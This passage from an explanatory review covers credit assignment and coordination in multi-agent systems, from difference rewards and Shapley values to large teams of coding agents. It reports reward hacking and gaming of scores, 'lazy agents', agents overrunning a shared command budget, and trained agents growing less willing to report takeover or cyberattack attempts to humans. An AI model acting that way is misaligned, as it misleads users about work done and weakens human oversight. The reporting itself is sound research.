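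Rewarding every agent with the whole collective value has the same property, but that reward is harder to learn from. Suppose 100 agents each add a number to the total, and each number varies independently by about 1 from round to round. The total varies by about 10, which hides the effect of a choice that adds 1. An agent's difference reward is its own number, which varies by only about 1.

In simulations, Wolpert and Tumer had network routers learn from estimated difference rewards. When every router chose the lowest-cost path, adding a link to a network like the one above raised the average cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 under the heaviest traffic they tested. With difference rewards, the cost rose only from 72.3 to 73.4. However, an algorithm with full knowledge of the network made some of the learners' decisions. Without it, the learners did only about as well as lowest-cost routing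 on this network, and worse on a larger one.

### Why agents stop at a stable outcome

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no agent can increase its own reward by changing only its own choice. In a *potential game*, a single function, the potential, reflects how each agent's reward changes when that agent alone changes its choice. In an exact potential game, the potential and the agent's reward change by the same amount. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) note in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* that difference rewards create an exact potential game whose potential is the collective value.

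If agents take turns and switch only when they gain, the collective value rises with every switch. If there are finitely many combinations of choices, the switching eventually stops at a Nash equilibrium. The best combination is always one of the equilibria, since no agent can improve on it.

Suppose two agents choose between a task worth 10 and a task worth 4, and each task counts once however many agents do it. Here are their rewards if they split a task's value equally, and if they receive difference rewards:

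| Tasks chosen | Total value | Equal shares | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 10 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| One chooses 10, the other 4 | 14 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 |
| Both choose 4 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

Under equal sharing, both agents stay on the first task, because leaving would reduce an agent's reward from 5 to 4. The total is 10. Under difference rewards, either agent gains 4 by leaving, so they separate and the total is 14.

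The argument depends on the agents taking turns. If both start on the first task and switch at the same moment, they both end up on the second. They could switch back and forth together forever, like the two robots that keep swapping places when they try to meet.

### How much value a stable outcome can lose

Difference rewards make the best outcome stable, but worse outcomes may be stable too. Suppose two tasks are each worth 10. Agent A can do either, while agent B can do only the first task or nothing. If A does the first task and B does nothing, the total is 10. Neither agent gains by changing its choice alone, because the total would still be 10. The total rises to 20 only if A moves to the second task and B takes the first.

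This example relies on ties, but similar ones don't. If the second task is worth 9 and B's alternative is a small job worth 1, either agent would lose by moving alone, so they stay at a total of 11 out of a possible 19.

Vetta proved in 2002 that every Nash equilibrium has at least half of the best possible collective value if the collective value and the agents' rewards each meet two conditions. Extra work must never lower the collective value, and it must add no more when others are doing a lot than when they are doing little. Each agent's reward must be at least its difference reward, and the rewards must not add up to more than the collective value. Difference rewards meet both conditions on rewards whenever the collective value meets both conditions on extra work.

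The proof that the best allocation is worth at most twice as much as an equilibrium is short when each agent does one task, each task counts only once and agents receive difference rewards. Take a task that the best allocation includes but the equilibrium leaves undone. The agent that does it in the best allocation could switch to it and earn its full value. At equilibrium no agent can gain by switching, so that agent's current reward must be at least as large. All the rewards together are at most the equilibrium's total value, so the undone tasks are worth no more than that total. The other tasks in the best allocation are already done at the equilibrium, so they are also worth no more than that total.

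The guarantee fails for tasks that agents can only do together. If a load worth 10 takes two agents to lift, one agent lifting alone adds nothing, so both doing nothing is a stable outcome, with a value of 0 out of a possible 10.

### Rewards with a better guarantee

*Covering Games* (Gairing, 2009) gives a reward rule for tasks whose value counts only once, however many agents do them. The rule guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total value. An agent that does a task alone gets the task's full value. If there is no limit on the number of agents, two agents on the same task each get about 42% of its value, and three each get about 25%.

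With two tasks worth 10, this reward removes the bad outcome. B now earns 4.2 by joining A on the first task, so it does, and A then moves to the second task to earn 10. The total is 20. But with tasks worth 10 and 4, both agents stay on the first, because 4.2 is more than 4. They produce 10, while difference rewards would have led them to 14. A reward with a stronger worst-case guarantee can therefore produce less in a particular case. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) studies how to design rewards that take both the worst and the best equilibrium into account.

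*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) extended this approach to other kinds of collective value. In one example, vehicles choose targets. If a target is worth 100 and each vehicle succeeds with probability 1/2, one vehicle produces an expected value of 50 and two produce 75, so the difference reward for each of the two is 25. Difference rewards guarantee half of the best value here, and the paper found rewards that guarantee considerably more. It computes them with a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently, which has only n + 1 variables for n agents.

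### Sharing out the whole value

Difference rewards often don't add up to the collective value. For example, if two agents both do a task worth 10 that either could do alone, each receives 0. This doesn't matter for robots, whose rewards are only numbers in a program, but it does matter if the rewards are payments that must add up to a fixed income.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved that any rule that shares out the whole value and guarantees an equilibrium, whatever tasks the agents can choose from, must be a generalized weighted Shapley value. An agent's ordinary *Shapley value* is the amount it adds when the agents arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. For two agents on the task worth 10, whoever arrives first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 5. The weighted versions favor some agents over others.

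Marden and Wierman had shown that, under weighted Shapley values, which share out all of the value, even the best equilibrium can have only half the best possible value. Equal sharing comes close to this when 100 agents can all do one large task worth 100, and each also has a private task worth 0.99. If all of them do the large task, each receives 1, so nobody leaves and the total is 100. Anyone doing a private task would gain by switching to the large task, so this is the only equilibrium. The best allocation has one agent on the large task and 99 on their private tasks, for a total of about 198.

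Shapley values can also take much longer to compute than difference rewards. For 20 agents, the calculation may require the values of about a million groups, while a difference reward requires only two values.

### What the designer has to know

To calculate a difference reward, a designer needs a formula for the collective value and a record of what the agents did. In Wolpert and Tumer's method, the designer removes one agent from the record and applies the formula again, without predicting how the other agents would have reacted to its absence.

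Deciding what else to erase is harder. If an agent's action affects what happens to others later, the designer must also estimate and erase those effects. In the routing simulations, Wolpert and Tumer erased all traffic with the same destination as the agent's, which they admit was a poor estimate.

In Paccagnan and colleagues' model, the designer needs to know how a task's value can depend on the number of agents doing it, but not which tasks exist or who can do them. An agent then needs information only about the tasks it can choose. However, the guarantee holds only once the agents reach an equilibrium, and in general no fast method of finding one is known. The agents in the model also don't face most of the gaps in information that make decentralized planning so hard.

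Many jobs have no suitable formula. For example, a test can score a program that three language models wrote together, but it can't show what the score would have been without one of them.

### Training a team on one score

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. A team of language models usually receives one score at the end, after its members have written many messages. The *credit assignment* problem is working out which agent or message deserves the credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, covers 69 papers, only six of which are about teams.

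The simplest solution is to give every member of a team the same credit. *s$^3$* (2026) describes a method in which eight separate teams attempt the same problem. If four succeed and four fail, everything the successful teams wrote gets credit of about +1, and everything the others wrote gets about −1. Behavior equally common in both groups gets no net credit. But a member that contributed nothing to its team's success still gets the full +1. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports "lazy agents" in such teams and traces them to the formula that a common training method optimizes.

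Shared credit can still produce useful teams. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play a chief executive and up to eight specialists it could hire. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, the full team beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. On a set of advanced proof problems, the team scored 39.0% and the single agent 23.8%.

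Much of this gain came from extra computation. A single agent that could write as much as the whole team recovered about four-fifths of the gain, although the team would finish in about a third of the time. Training also penalized the model for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed, so the shared score wasn't the only reason it used large teams. The result shows that a team can improve without individual credit, but Zarov and colleagues didn't compare shared credit with individual credit, so individual credit might still help.

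### Estimating each agent's contribution

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward to a pair of models. A Thinker writes out reasoning, and a Solver uses it to answer a math problem. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score alone, so the Thinker gets no credit for a correct answer the Solver would have reached anyway.

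In the main comparison, this method improved on shared credit by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on a standard set of 500 math problems, for all four base models. Results on other tests were mixed. On one set of competition problems, a Llama model's score rose from 25% with shared credit to 35%, but a Qwen model's fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used more computation than shared credit.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent is removed, the next agent reads an empty message, which may never happen in normal work. This shifts the credit for all the removed agent's possible messages by the same amount, so their order stays the same but comparisons between agents become unreliable.

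The C3 method replaces a message instead of deleting it. It goes back to the point where an agent wrote the message, samples an alternative and has the rest of the team continue from there. In training, one agent wrote two plans for each problem, and a second agent tried to solve the problem four times from each plan. If one plan leads to three correct answers and the other to one, their average scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The difference between these scores gives the first plan a credit of +0.5 and the second −0.5.

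On the same 500 problems, pairs trained this way reached 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for shared credit and 69.3% for a method that uses a learned model to predict credit. These are averages over five training runs in which agents could write only short answers. With a longer answer limit and one run per method, C3 raised the starting model's average on four benchmarks by 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for the prediction method.

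C3 also requires a record of everything that affects what happens next, including memory and tool results. If an agent has sent an email or changed an outside website, restoring the conversation text doesn't undo that.

Long chains are even harder. Chen and colleagues ranked the first agent's alternative messages using half of the continuations, then again using the other half. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 for a team of two, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten. The method had little to detect in the longest chain because the first agent's choice of message made little difference.

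Rewarding agents for helping can determine whether a team cooperates at all. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a cooking task in which one agent supplies an item and another puts it in place. When both agents received credit for the placement, the average return was about 66. When only the agent that placed the item received credit, the return fell to 0.4.

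### What trained agents pursue

The equilibrium theorems assume that agents maximize the rewards they are given. A trained language model has learned habits that scored well during training, and those habits may not be what the designer wanted.

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, trained teams of small models to find contradictions in a collection of documents. They measured recall (the share of real contradictions that the team found), precision (the share of reported contradictions that were real) and F1, which combines the two. Here are the results for teams of four:

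| Credit during training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% |
| Each agent's own score | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| The team's score | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Mostly Shapley values | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% |

Agents that received the team's score reported more contradictions, and most of the reports were wrong. This was consistent with their objective. He and colleagues show that a new claim raises the expected F1 if its chance of being true is more than half the current F1, so at an F1 of 10%, even a guess with a 6% chance of being true is worthwhile. With Shapley values, agents that report the same true finding share the credit for it, and the penalty for a false claim falls on the agent that made it. This was the only form of credit that made the teams more precise than before training.

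Agents can also score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Zarov and colleagues found such problems in their training tasks, including leaked reference answers, solutions that agents could recover from their surroundings, and lookup tables. A team that reward hacks may cooperate perfectly and still fail to do what the user wanted.

A collective reward can also change behavior that it doesn't measure. Zarov and colleagues tested their teams in simulated situations where other agents were trying to take control from humans, carry out a cyberattack or falsify a safety report. At every stage of training, the agents being tested almost always refused to take part. But in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, they became less likely to report the problem to a human as training went on. In the safety-report scenario, reporting fell partway through training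 and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but they haven't tested this explanation.

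## Teams of AI coding agents given one shared task

Most teams of language-model agents have no individual scores and have never trained together. A user describes the result they want from the team in words, such as "write a compiler that can build Linux", and a person or a program has to divide the work into jobs. Researchers have mostly studied this with programming, where tests can check the combined result.

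### How much faster a team can be

Part of a job usually has to happen in sequence, which limits how much extra agents can help. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes, and 90 of those minutes are work that several agents can share. Five agents need 10 minutes for the sequential part and 90/5 = 18 minutes for the rest. They finish in 28 minutes, about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. A team of any size needs more than 10 minutes, so no team can be ten times as fast.

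This is *Amdahl's law*, which dates from 1967. If agents can share a fraction p of the work, s agents can speed it up by at most:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski and colleagues compared this limit with teams of one to five agents. The members of each team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. There were three projects: a math library, an analysis of sales data and a library for drawing vector graphics. Each consisted of 20 short functions, with a test for every function. The researchers varied how many of the functions formed a chain, in which each function needs the one before it:

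| Version | Functions in the chain | Independent functions | Limit for five agents | Limit for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

These limits are slightly too strict because Amdahl's law assumes that the other agents wait during the sequential part, but in these projects they could write independent functions during that time. If every function took equally long, five agents could finish the highly parallel version in four steps instead of 20.

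In the first experiment, a script assigned every function to an agent before work began. As expected, teams gained most on the highly parallel version and almost nothing on the highly serial one. The typical speedup on the highly parallel version was 2.19, across teams whose speedup limits ranged from 1.8 for two agents to 3.6 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams accounted for most of the shortfall from these limits, and Claude teams were not significantly below them.

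On the highly serial version, these teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

### When agents divide the work themselves

In the second experiment, the agents saw a list of the 20 functions and chose which ones to write. Here are the medians for all teams:

| Measure | Script assigns the work | Agents choose |
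|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |
| Extra time the slowest agent takes per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A typical self-organized team was therefore slower than one agent working alone. Its members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' files, and tried to write functions whose dependencies did not exist yet. In one run, all three agents claimed the first function in the first round. The function had to format numbers for a drawing, and one agent planned to round to two decimal places while another planned to round to three.

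Self-organized teams also sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which agents talked but finished nothing. One Claude agent reported 13 rounds in a row that it was still blocked. The one advantage of choosing freely was that fast agents could take over work from slow ones.

The comparison probably makes the self-organized teams look better than they were. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that took too long and excluded those that never finished. All 91 repeats were of self-organized teams. But the experiment doesn't show that a lead agent would have done as well as the script, which knew all the dependencies in advance. The functions were also very short, so coordination took up a larger share of the work than it might in a bigger project.

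### What happens in larger networks

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on five standard problems from distributed computing, including leader election and agreement on either 0 or 1. Every agent had a unique name and could exchange messages only with its neighbors, in synchronous rounds. In networks of 4 to 16 agents, the best of ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80% of the problems, and the weakest, Claude 3.5 Haiku, solved 26%. Success generally fell as networks grew. The paper tested one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with up to 100 agents, and it solved almost nothing at that size.

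Part of this decline comes from the scoring, because a solution counted only if every agent answered correctly. If each agent independently had a 97% chance of being right, all would be right 89% of the time in a network of four, 61% in a network of 16 and 5% in a network of 100.

The agents had enough information but lacked a shared rule, as in the experiments where they had to agree on a number. They could have used their names to elect a leader, since there were enough rounds for every name to reach everyone. The agreement problem was even easier because the agents had no starting values to respect, so always answering 0 would have solved it without any messages. But some agents settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others chose one without telling their neighbors. Agents also tended to believe their neighbors, even when the neighbors were mistaken.

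A 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues found similar problems in everyday agent software. It covers more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven frameworks and sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, such as vague roles; misalignment between agents, such as lost or conflicting information; and inadequate checking of the result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that failure rates in this study ranged from 41% to 87%, and that 79% of the failures came from specification and coordination rather than from the limits of the underlying model.

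The percentage makes that division look clearer than it is. If an agent fails because its role description was vague, the remedy could be a clearer description or a better model, which might have guessed what the designer meant.

Another problem with comparing team designs is that one team often has more information or tools than the other. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov held the model, tools and prompt template constant and compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 prediction-market questions. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two designs differed significantly.

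### When every agent is right and the result is wrong

Some failures would occur even if every agent reasoned perfectly, because each agent sees only part of the situation. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that a rule can always choose an acceptable action if and only if, for every view an agent might have, at least one action is acceptable in all the situations that would produce that view.

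Suppose an agent has to build on the current version of a document. The log shows that somebody published version 3, but the agent can't see the last entry. There are three possibilities:

| Hidden last entry | Current version | Valid action |
|---|---|---|
| Restore version 1 | 1 | Build on version 1 |
| Restore version 2 | 2 | Build on version 2 |
| Publish version 4 | 4 | Build on version 4 |

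The agent sees the same thing in all three cases, so a fixed rule makes it do the same thing each time, which is right in at most one case. Guessing at random can't guarantee more than a one-in-three chance of success, because the probabilities of choosing versions 1, 2 and 4 can't add up to more than 1. But if waiting for the missing entry also counts as valid, then waiting is right in every case.

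This applies the argument that Lynch found behind impossibility proofs to single decisions. The argument also covers teams, whose members can't discover the last entry by sending each other messages if none of them can see it, though messages may be enough if one member can.

Heng also describes a second kind of failure, in which the agents have all the relevant information but their work doesn't fit together. Suppose A and B must use the same date format, B and C must use the same format, and A and C must use different formats. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three, so checking each pair of agents separately would not reveal the problem. Checking pairs is enough if the connections between agents form a tree, such as a chain from planner to programmer to tester, but it can fail if they form a loop.

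A shared budget causes the same problem. If two agents may spend $10 between them and have spent nothing, each can see that spending $6 is allowed. If both do so at once, they spend $12. Every local check passes but the combined result is wrong, as with the line of cells that can't find its middle.

### Testing the theorem on agents

Heng tested the case of the hidden entry with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. In each of 40 tasks, the agent had to name the current version of a setting from a log of 60 events. It succeeded in all 40 when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, it succeeded in 12 to 17, close to the one in three expected from guessing. More reasoning, a second agent as a verifier and a majority vote of five attempts each made no significant difference. When one sentence stating the current version was added, the agent again succeeded in all 40 tasks.

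This result follows from how Heng built the tasks, so it confirms the theorem but doesn't measure how often agents lack such facts. The mistakes are more informative. In a follow-up with 80 tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 did much worse than chance because it assumed in 76 of them that the hidden event had changed nothing.

The shared budget is a more realistic test. A team consisting of a planner, an executor and a verifier could run 20 commands in total. There were five runs for each version:

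| Version | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that can see the current count | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

The ordinary teams ran between 57 and 72 commands. When teams could see the count, the median fell from 70 to 29, which was still over the limit. Enforcing the limit didn't reduce the teams' average progress on the task.

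Heng concludes that a shared limit needs an owner, a part of the system that can enforce it. This is good advice, but the theorem doesn't explain the second row of the table. An agent that sees an up-to-date count of 20 has enough information to stop. A model that followed the limit more carefully could have passed this test, as long as two agents didn't use the last command at the same moment.

Another experiment showed that splitting information among agents can cause errors. Agents had to decide which terms in seven vocabularies meant the same thing. One agent that saw all the proposed matches left no hidden contradictions in 40 tasks. When separate agents each handled one pair of vocabularies, the combined result contained a hidden contradiction in nine of the tasks. Checking each pair separately found none of these, while checking the whole network of matches found all nine. To repair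 a contradiction, every agent involved deleted its own match, although deleting one would have been enough, and the overall quality of the matches fell slightly.

### What coordinated the largest teams

AI companies have published detailed accounts of much larger projects. Their own employees wrote these accounts, and most describe a single project without a comparison, but they help show what the agents needed.

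Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents had no leader and didn't message each other. To claim a job, an agent added a text file with the job's name to a shared *repository*, which stores a project's files and their history. If another agent had already claimed the job, the repository rejected the second claim. Tests showed what still needed work. In two weeks, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux, at a cost of just under $20,000.

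This worked well while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could choose a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the core of Linux, a single giant task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle a random selection of most of the files, so that different agents found bugs in different files. In Amdahl's terms, this increased the share of the work that agents could do in parallel. Some pairs of files still failed together, even though each file worked on its own.

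A similar system of claims failed at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents with equal status slowed to the speed of two or three. They held their claims too long or forgot to release them, and they spent most of their time waiting. A version without locks was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult jobs and made small, safe changes. Cursor solved this by separating planners, which divide up the work, from workers, which carry it out. Hundreds of workers then wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser.

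The planners could only work from what the user had written. In Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, an instruction to implement the official web standards led agents to spend time on features that hardly anyone uses. The first version of the browser also had a design that couldn't be extended into a complete one, which Lin attributes to the initial specification.

Cursor later ran its old and new systems on the same job with the same models, which makes this the best evidence that coordination matters in large teams. The agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without seeing the original code or the tests used for grading. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, gives these figures for teams that used Grok 4.5:

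| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between agents' changes | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Main components of the program | 54, including three separate SQL packages | 9 |

Cursor paused the old run before its second hour was over. Across all four combinations of models, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the tests after four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. The new system eventually passed all the tests with every combination.

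The new system differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show which change helped most. Planners had to make sure no two groups were deciding the same question. They recorded decisions in shared documents, and code that relied on a decision had to refer to the document. When two changes conflicted, a separate agent merged them. Lin had earlier found that workers could resolve conflicts themselves and that a central merging agent slowed everyone down, but the earlier system handled about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak, compared with about 1,000 a second in the new one.

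Agents could also change a central part of the program and leave a comment explaining why. Code that depended on the old version then stopped compiling, and the agents responsible for it found the comment and updated their work. This is stigmergy, as in TERMES, except that the agents respond to error messages instead of the heights of stacks.

Translating an existing program is easier to divide. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how 64 Claude agents translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Each of the original program's 1,448 files was a job with a detailed specification. A guide explained how to translate common patterns, two other agents reviewed every change, and the existing tests checked the result. The work took 11 days and, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, cost about $165,000.

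In all these projects, people or ordinary software supplied much of the coordination. The agents wrote the code, but Carlini worked out how to split up the Linux task, Cursor's engineers divided the agents into planners and workers, and Sumner spent about three hours developing the translation guide with Claude.

### Agents that are safe alone but not together

Two actions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose a company keeps two copies of its customer records, and two agents are trying to free up space. One agent sees that the second copy exists and deletes the first, while at the same moment the other sees that the first copy exists and deletes the second. Together they delete all the records, even though each followed the rule "never delete the only copy".

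Something similar happened early in the Bun project. One agent ran a command that temporarily sets aside unfinished changes, and another ran the command that restores them. Then an agent ran a command that discards unfinished changes. Programmers working alone routinely use these commands, but the agents shared a folder, so each command affected every agent's work, and Sumner had to prohibit all three.

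*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general argument that accidents can come from interactions between parts that all work as designed, so checking each part can't replace checking the whole system. Good behavior is also harder to define when agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the same act can be faithful to one agent's user and a failure for another agent's user.

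One remedy, borrowed from databases, is for each agent to record everything it relied on when choosing an action. The system then carries out the action only if none of this has changed, with the check and the action performed as one indivisible step. The result is the same as if the agents had taken turns. In the example, the system would reject the second deletion because the other copy no longer exists.

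Heng tested this in a simulated phone company's customer service. In ten runs, a figure changed after the agent had read it. The agent acted on the old figure every time, and each action passed the ordinary policy checks, but this never happened with the database method. In 15 other runs, Heng secretly undid a change the agent had made. Agents with the ordinary checks almost always treated the job as done, while those that received a notice redid the change every time.

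The results show that testing agents one at a time, or checking each action only against the current rules, can miss these failures. Heng caused the failures deliberately, so the results don't measure how often they occur.

### Would better models solve these problems?

There is good evidence that better models remove some coordination failures. In AgentsNet, the strongest model solved three times as many problems as the weakest. When Carlini tested several generations of Claude on the compiler project, earlier models could barely produce a working compiler. A more careful agent would also avoid many of the failures at Cursor, such as forgetting to release a lock. A model that can handle a whole job alone has no teammates to conflict with, as in the experiment where one agent saw all the vocabulary matches.

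Cemri and colleagues disagree. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they argue that better models won't be enough because even an organization of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. Cursor's comparison supports them, since the same models did much better in a better system. A newer model can also do worse. Lin had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol in the SQLite test but dropped it because its agents fell into runaway spirals that the other models didn't produce. Lin thought the model was more sensitive to the exact wording of its prompts, and there was no time to adjust them.

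The two sides are partly talking about different failures. If the agents have the necessary information between them, a good enough model might work out how to share it and follow a common rule. But if two agents act at the same moment, or a fact is hidden from all of them, better reasoning can't guarantee the right result. Better judgment can still help, because an agent can learn to look for missing information. Heng's agents solved all 40 tasks when they had a tool that could read the hidden event, and 13 when they had a tool that couldn't.
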